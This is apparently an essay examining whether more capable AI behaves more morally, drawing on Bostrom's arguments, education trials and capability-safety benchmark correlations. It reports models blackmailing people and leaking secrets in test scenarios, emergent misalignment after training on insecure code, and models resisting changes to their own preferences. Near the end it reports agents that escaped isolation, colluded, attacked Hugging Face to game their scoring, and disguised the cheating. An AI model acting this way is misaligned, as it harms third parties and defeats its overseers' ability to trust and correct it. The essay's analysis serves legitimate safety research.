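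I find this argument more appealing than its critics usually allow, but it requires that there are moral truths, that intelligence is enough to find them, and that an agent that finds them will act on them. Bostrom answers that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else moral understanding takes. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and can plan well around his preference. Parfit considered him irrational, and Bostrom says we can agree and still call him intelligent.

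A moral realist can reply that it is arbitrary to imagine a mind that reasons brilliantly about everything except what to value. But morality seems to differ from mathematics, where a mistake in arithmetic eventually leads to a contradiction. A mind that wants only paperclips may never run into one, so reasoning alone might not correct it. And if an AI did discover the true morality, that morality might demand things of us that we would hate.

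Pearl and Bareinboim's work also shows what evidence the moral-insight reply would need. If intelligence changes an agent's values, then z is part of how x affects y, not a fixed background condition like age, and the simple formula gives the wrong answer. The correct version replaces P*(z) with P*(z|do(x)), the values that machines would have if someone raised their intelligence. If clever people do become kinder as they learn more, we would learn only the human version, P(z|do(x)), and would still have to find out whether the same happens in machines.

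### The reply that models learn from people

Bostrom wrote in 2012, when it was natural to picture an AI with a short, explicit goal. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them further on human feedback. Bostrom did consider a similar case, writing that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. A language model is not a copy of a brain, but it is also very different from an AI whose goal is to count sand.

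Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a detailed case for optimism along these lines in their essay *AI is easy to control*. The essay put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Belrose and Pope argued that human values can't be very complicated, because children pick them up within a few years. Developers also have far more access to an AI than parents have to a child. They can adjust its network directly, put it through the same situation thousands of times and wipe its memory after each trial. Belrose and Pope expected each generation of controllable AI to help control the next.

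Nate Soares, who is much more pessimistic, accepts that AI will understand what people want. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, he worries that it will care about something else, which happens to match our wishes during training but stops matching them when circumstances or abilities change. He compares this to evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors desires that, at the time, led them to leave more descendants. Those descendants understood the facts about reproduction but wanted other things, and they invented birth control and ice cream.

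Joe Carlsmith thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading in one important respect. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about reproductive fitness as such, because nobody had the concept until recently. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, so training can build motives around them. Carlsmith grants that a system can know what honesty is without caring about it. He thinks only that having these concepts makes human-like motives more likely, which seems right to me. Thorstad makes a related point about misunderstood instructions. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why. One conversation is only weak evidence against the old picture of an AI that takes every order literally, but it does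 count.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what kind of AI people will build. Byrnes expects systems that go on learning after release, as brains do, so he doubts that we can learn much about next year's version from experiments on today's. In the discussion under *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose answered that developers can include this learning in their experiments, and denied that her argument depends on AI resembling a language model. Another commenter questioned the plan to have each generation of AI control the next. The plan works if every generation is thoroughly aligned, but it could fail if AI systems behave well only while people can check what they do, since at some point the work becomes too hard for people to check.

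A model's humane conversation may also be a poor sign that the human findings apply to it. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a variant of their example in which researchers don't know anyone's age and use language skills as a stand-in. If New Yorkers acquire those skills at a different age, two people with the same score in the two cities may be decades apart in age and will respond differently to the treatment. Kind and thoughtful words are a similar stand-in. Among people, they are a fair guide to how someone will behave, because the same upbringing shapes both speech and conduct. A model learns to produce those words in a different way, so we can learn how well they predict its behavior only by observing models.

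## What AI systems show so far

Two kinds of observation bear on Andreessen's argument. Researchers test the augmentation claim by giving AI to some people and comparing them with others who work without it. An AI system that does well working alone is evidence of capability, not augmentation. Researchers test the agent claim by observing the choices models make and checking whether more capable models choose better.

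### A tutor for every child

Andreessen promised every child an AI tutor. Learning is a good test of the augmentation claim because much of the benefit of intelligence seems to come through education. If AI tutors helped children learn more, many of the other outcomes on his list might follow.

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed research on AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect, and most of those 52 were trials that chose at random who got the AI. Students who have AI do work for them, such as writing essay text or answering homework, can learn less. Results are better when students use AI to explain new material or comment on their own attempts, but several trials of that kind found no gain.

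One study in the review, by Rismanchian and colleagues, used data from a US mathematics platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on practice problems written as text, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They then did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems in supervised tests. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a starker case at Brown University, where students in a course that supposedly banned AI averaged 96% on a take-home exam and 49% on the supervised final.

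Contractor and Reyes got a better result in a trial that asked 211 US undergraduates to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, using either generative AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more about the topic straight afterwards and still did a week later. Students who had mainly asked for explanations kept more of their gains than those who had mainly asked for drafts. But the students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have kept more because they were keener to learn.

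In the largest trial of a tutor that the review describes in detail, Chung and colleagues followed 770 high school students in Taiwan through a five-month programming course. All the students had the same AI tutor. Some got practice problems in an order adapted to how they were learning, and the rest got them in a fixed order from easy to hard. The adapted order raised scores on an exam taken without AI by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Because both groups had the tutor, the trial can't show how much the tutor itself helped.

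Deming is more hopeful than the Stanford reviewers. He read 75 studies and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. Researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished, so he looked separately at 14 studies with plans registered in advance. Nine of those were positive, almost the same share as in the full set. That is reassuring, though with 14 studies, chance alone could easily shift the share by 13 percentage points. There is more reason to doubt pooled estimates. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in research syntheses on AI in education, all of which had favoured AI.

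Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether the gains from AI tutoring last. The follow-ups that found lasting gains took place three days to a week after the lesson, whereas the benefits of intelligence in the Scottish studies built up over decades. So AI tutoring can work, and Andreessen's promise is plausible for students who use AI to learn, but nobody has shown that the tutoring changes the course of a childhood.

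### AI help at work

Trials that give teachers and teaching assistants AI help at work also test Andreessen's other promise, an AI assistant for every adult. Lu and colleagues gave AI suggestions to teaching assistants at a US university, who then wrote nearly twice as much feedback, of higher quality, in the same time. Students who received this feedback revised their work better but did not do significantly better on a later test.

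Sungu and colleagues tried a much broader tool with secondary teachers in Türkiye. The teachers mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they accepted with little revision. Their students' motivation and confidence fell, although nobody had told the students about the AI. Average test scores didn't change significantly, but scores fell among students whose teachers had been below average to begin with. By contrast, in an earlier trial, Wang and colleagues gave tutors expert-like suggestions during lessons, and the students of the weakest tutors gained most.

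The results may differ because Wang's tutors got specific advice when they needed it, while the Turkish teachers handed over a whole task. Walker and colleagues suggest something similar but caution that the trials don't isolate the cause. The Turkish trial also harmed people other than the teachers who used the AI. A study that measured only the teachers' output would have missed that harm, just as studies of individual success miss how one person's intelligence affects others.

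Whether people keep the AI also matters. An office worker who writes better letters with an assistant, and will always have one, may not need to write better without it. But a tutor is supposed to leave the child more able after the lesson ends. Gardella and colleagues compared 22 novice and intermediate programmers working with either an AI assistant or a human partner. The AI improved their work while they had it, but not when they repeated the tasks alone about a week later.

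### Do more capable models behave better?

One way to test the agent claim, following the human studies, is to measure the capability and conduct of many models and correlate the two. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues did this for dozens of models. They extracted a common factor from scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, much as psychologists do to find general intelligence. This factor, their measure of capability, explained about 71% of the variation among models trained for conversation. They then correlated the models' capability scores with their scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

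Ren and colleagues also considered the argument that more intelligent AI will be more moral because more intelligent people tend to cooperate more. They listed it among "dubious intuitive arguments" and preferred to look at data. Models' capability correlated at .82 with their scores on a test of whether they recognise everyday moral considerations. But more capable models were also more sycophantic (they more often repeated the answer the user preferred) and behaved less ethically in text-based adventure games. Ren and colleagues suggest that the first test measures what a model knows about morality and the other two measure what it tends to do.

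Later work has mostly looked at how models behave. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by finding out what a model believes and then pressuring it to say otherwise. *PropensityBench* (2025) scores how inclined models are to take harmful actions when they work as agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes one test of whether models blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, and another of whether they comply with harmful requests disguised to get past their safeguards.

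In the table, a positive number means that more capable models did better.

| Conduct or knowledge tested | Correlation with capability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | .82 | Ren and colleagues |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 | Ren and colleagues |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | -.67 | Ren and colleagues |
| Avoiding ethical violations in games | -.53 | Ren and colleagues |
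| Honesty under pressure | -.60 (with computing power used in training) | *The MASK Benchmark* |
| Avoiding harmful actions as an agent | .10 | *PropensityBench* |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | -.44 in 21 models, -.16 in 40 | Wang and colleagues |
| Resisting disguised harmful requests | .08 in 21 models, .34 in 41 | Wang and colleagues |

AI models' knowledge of morality clearly rises with capability, but their conduct doesn't reliably improve, and on some tests more capable models did worse. These negative results are less certain than they look. When Wang and colleagues added newer models, the correlation between capability and conduct on blackmail and leaks shrank towards zero, and among the 19 new models alone it was .07. Their samples are too small to tell whether this was a real change. An earlier correlation they found, -.64 between two safety scores in seven models, became .02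 in eighteen.

A model can also look safe because it lacks the skill to do harm. One benchmark in the same study measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. The model with the best safety score on that benchmark, a small version of Meta's Llama, scored second-lowest of eighteen models on a graduate-level science test. Under this scoring rule, more capable models could look more dangerous even if all the models were equally likely to attempt the harmful tasks.

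The clearest pattern in the study is that behaviour varied by developer. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks averaged -.14. After adjustment for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resisting disguised requests. The figures cover only seven developers with a few models each, but they fit the objection to Andreessen well. They suggest that a model's conduct depends heavily on its developer's choices, which its capability score doesn't measure.

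Results from newer models are similar. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well AI can apply abstract human rights to people's actual lives, and scores both capability and safety, meaning the avoidance of harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable of the 15 models by half a point, but it scored barely higher on safety than Kimi K2.6, which was more than a point less capable.

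There is also good evidence on the other side. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, found that larger models were safer in all five of the model series it compared. Most of the commercial models it tested were both safe and helpful. The paper suggests that larger models may absorb safety training more thoroughly. If so, capability helps only by making that training more effective, and the benefit depends on developers training for the right things.

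Correlations between AI models' capability and their behavior are hard to interpret because developers usually give a newer model more capability and better safety training at the same time. If the newer model behaves better, the improvement may have come entirely from the training. Worse behavior is also ambiguous, since capability may have made the model harder to train, or the developer may have taken less care. To separate the effects of capability and training, researchers would have to give models of different capability the same safety training, or give copies of one model different training.

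### What narrow training can change

Experiments on emergent misalignment come close to the second design. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security flaws and did not disclose them. The trained model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave essentially no malicious answers. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a class, the effect went away.

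The code was the same in both versions, but writing it was a deception in one and a favour in the other, and the model's conduct on unrelated subjects changed accordingly. The training was not meant to change the model's intelligence, so knowing GPT-4o's capability would not have helped anyone predict the result. *JMedEthicBench* found a less dramatic case in ordinary products. Models with extra training on medical text were less safe and less helpful than general models of similar size, possibly because the extra training overwrote some of what they had learned before.

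These findings should worry anyone who expects intelligence to bring good conduct automatically. They are less worrying for optimists who rely on careful training, because the version with the harmless explanation turned out fine.

### What models seem to prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models value. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose. They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce the choices. The probability that a model prefers x to y is:

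P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ uses the bell curve to convert the result into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the predicted chance that the model chooses the better one is about 84%. If the model chooses at random or contradicts itself, no values of μ and σ² will predict its choices well.

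The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also had more similar preferences, probably because developers train them on much the same text. So capability and values do not vary independently among today's models, even if they could in principle.

Larger models were more strongly opposed to AI gaining power by force, which favors Andreessen's argument. But they were also less willing to have their own preferences changed, as Bostrom had predicted of capable agents in general. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It might deny these views if asked directly.

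These preferences may not tell us much about behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) supports Mazeika and colleagues, finding that more capable models also have more coherent preferences when researchers infer them from choices between real tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found coherent stated preferences in all seven models it tested, but also a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model ranks countries differently depending on the deployment setting. The trade between American and Japanese lives may therefore reflect how the question was asked more than a lasting value.

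Even so, the research weakens Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals.

### Agents outside the test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

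Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They recognised that their actions were out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

This is another example of the gap between moral knowledge and conduct, this time outside a questionnaire. It also resembles the cooperation experiments with students, in which more intelligent players were better at keeping up a bargain that benefited both sides. The agents cooperated well too, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Capability made them better partners to each other, but that did not benefit people outside the group, and Hugging Face, which was outside it, was harmed.

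A defender of Andreessen could fairly reply that the situation was unusual. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on a single week, and did not cover the company's earlier incidents. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their account, but they said they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

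The incident also doesn't show how often agents misbehave in general, because the rate depends on which agents are counted. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those that OpenAI launched, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly joined in. Neither rate would predict what an agent does for an ordinary customer with a task it can complete.

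Recording more incidents doesn't solve this problem unless someone also counts the cases where nothing went wrong. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and it has asked companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst. A log would help show what triggered each incident. To compare older models with newer ones, researchers would also need to know how many tasks each model performed, how much freedom it had and how closely people monitored it. A more capable model usually gets harder work and more chances to do damage.

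Tests avoid the counting problem, because researchers know how many times they ran each scenario. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The agents in the Hugging Face case thought at length about how an automated scorer would judge them, and tried to make their cheating look legitimate. A model that can do this could also behave well only while it believes someone is grading its conduct, and a more capable model would probably be better at telling when someone is.
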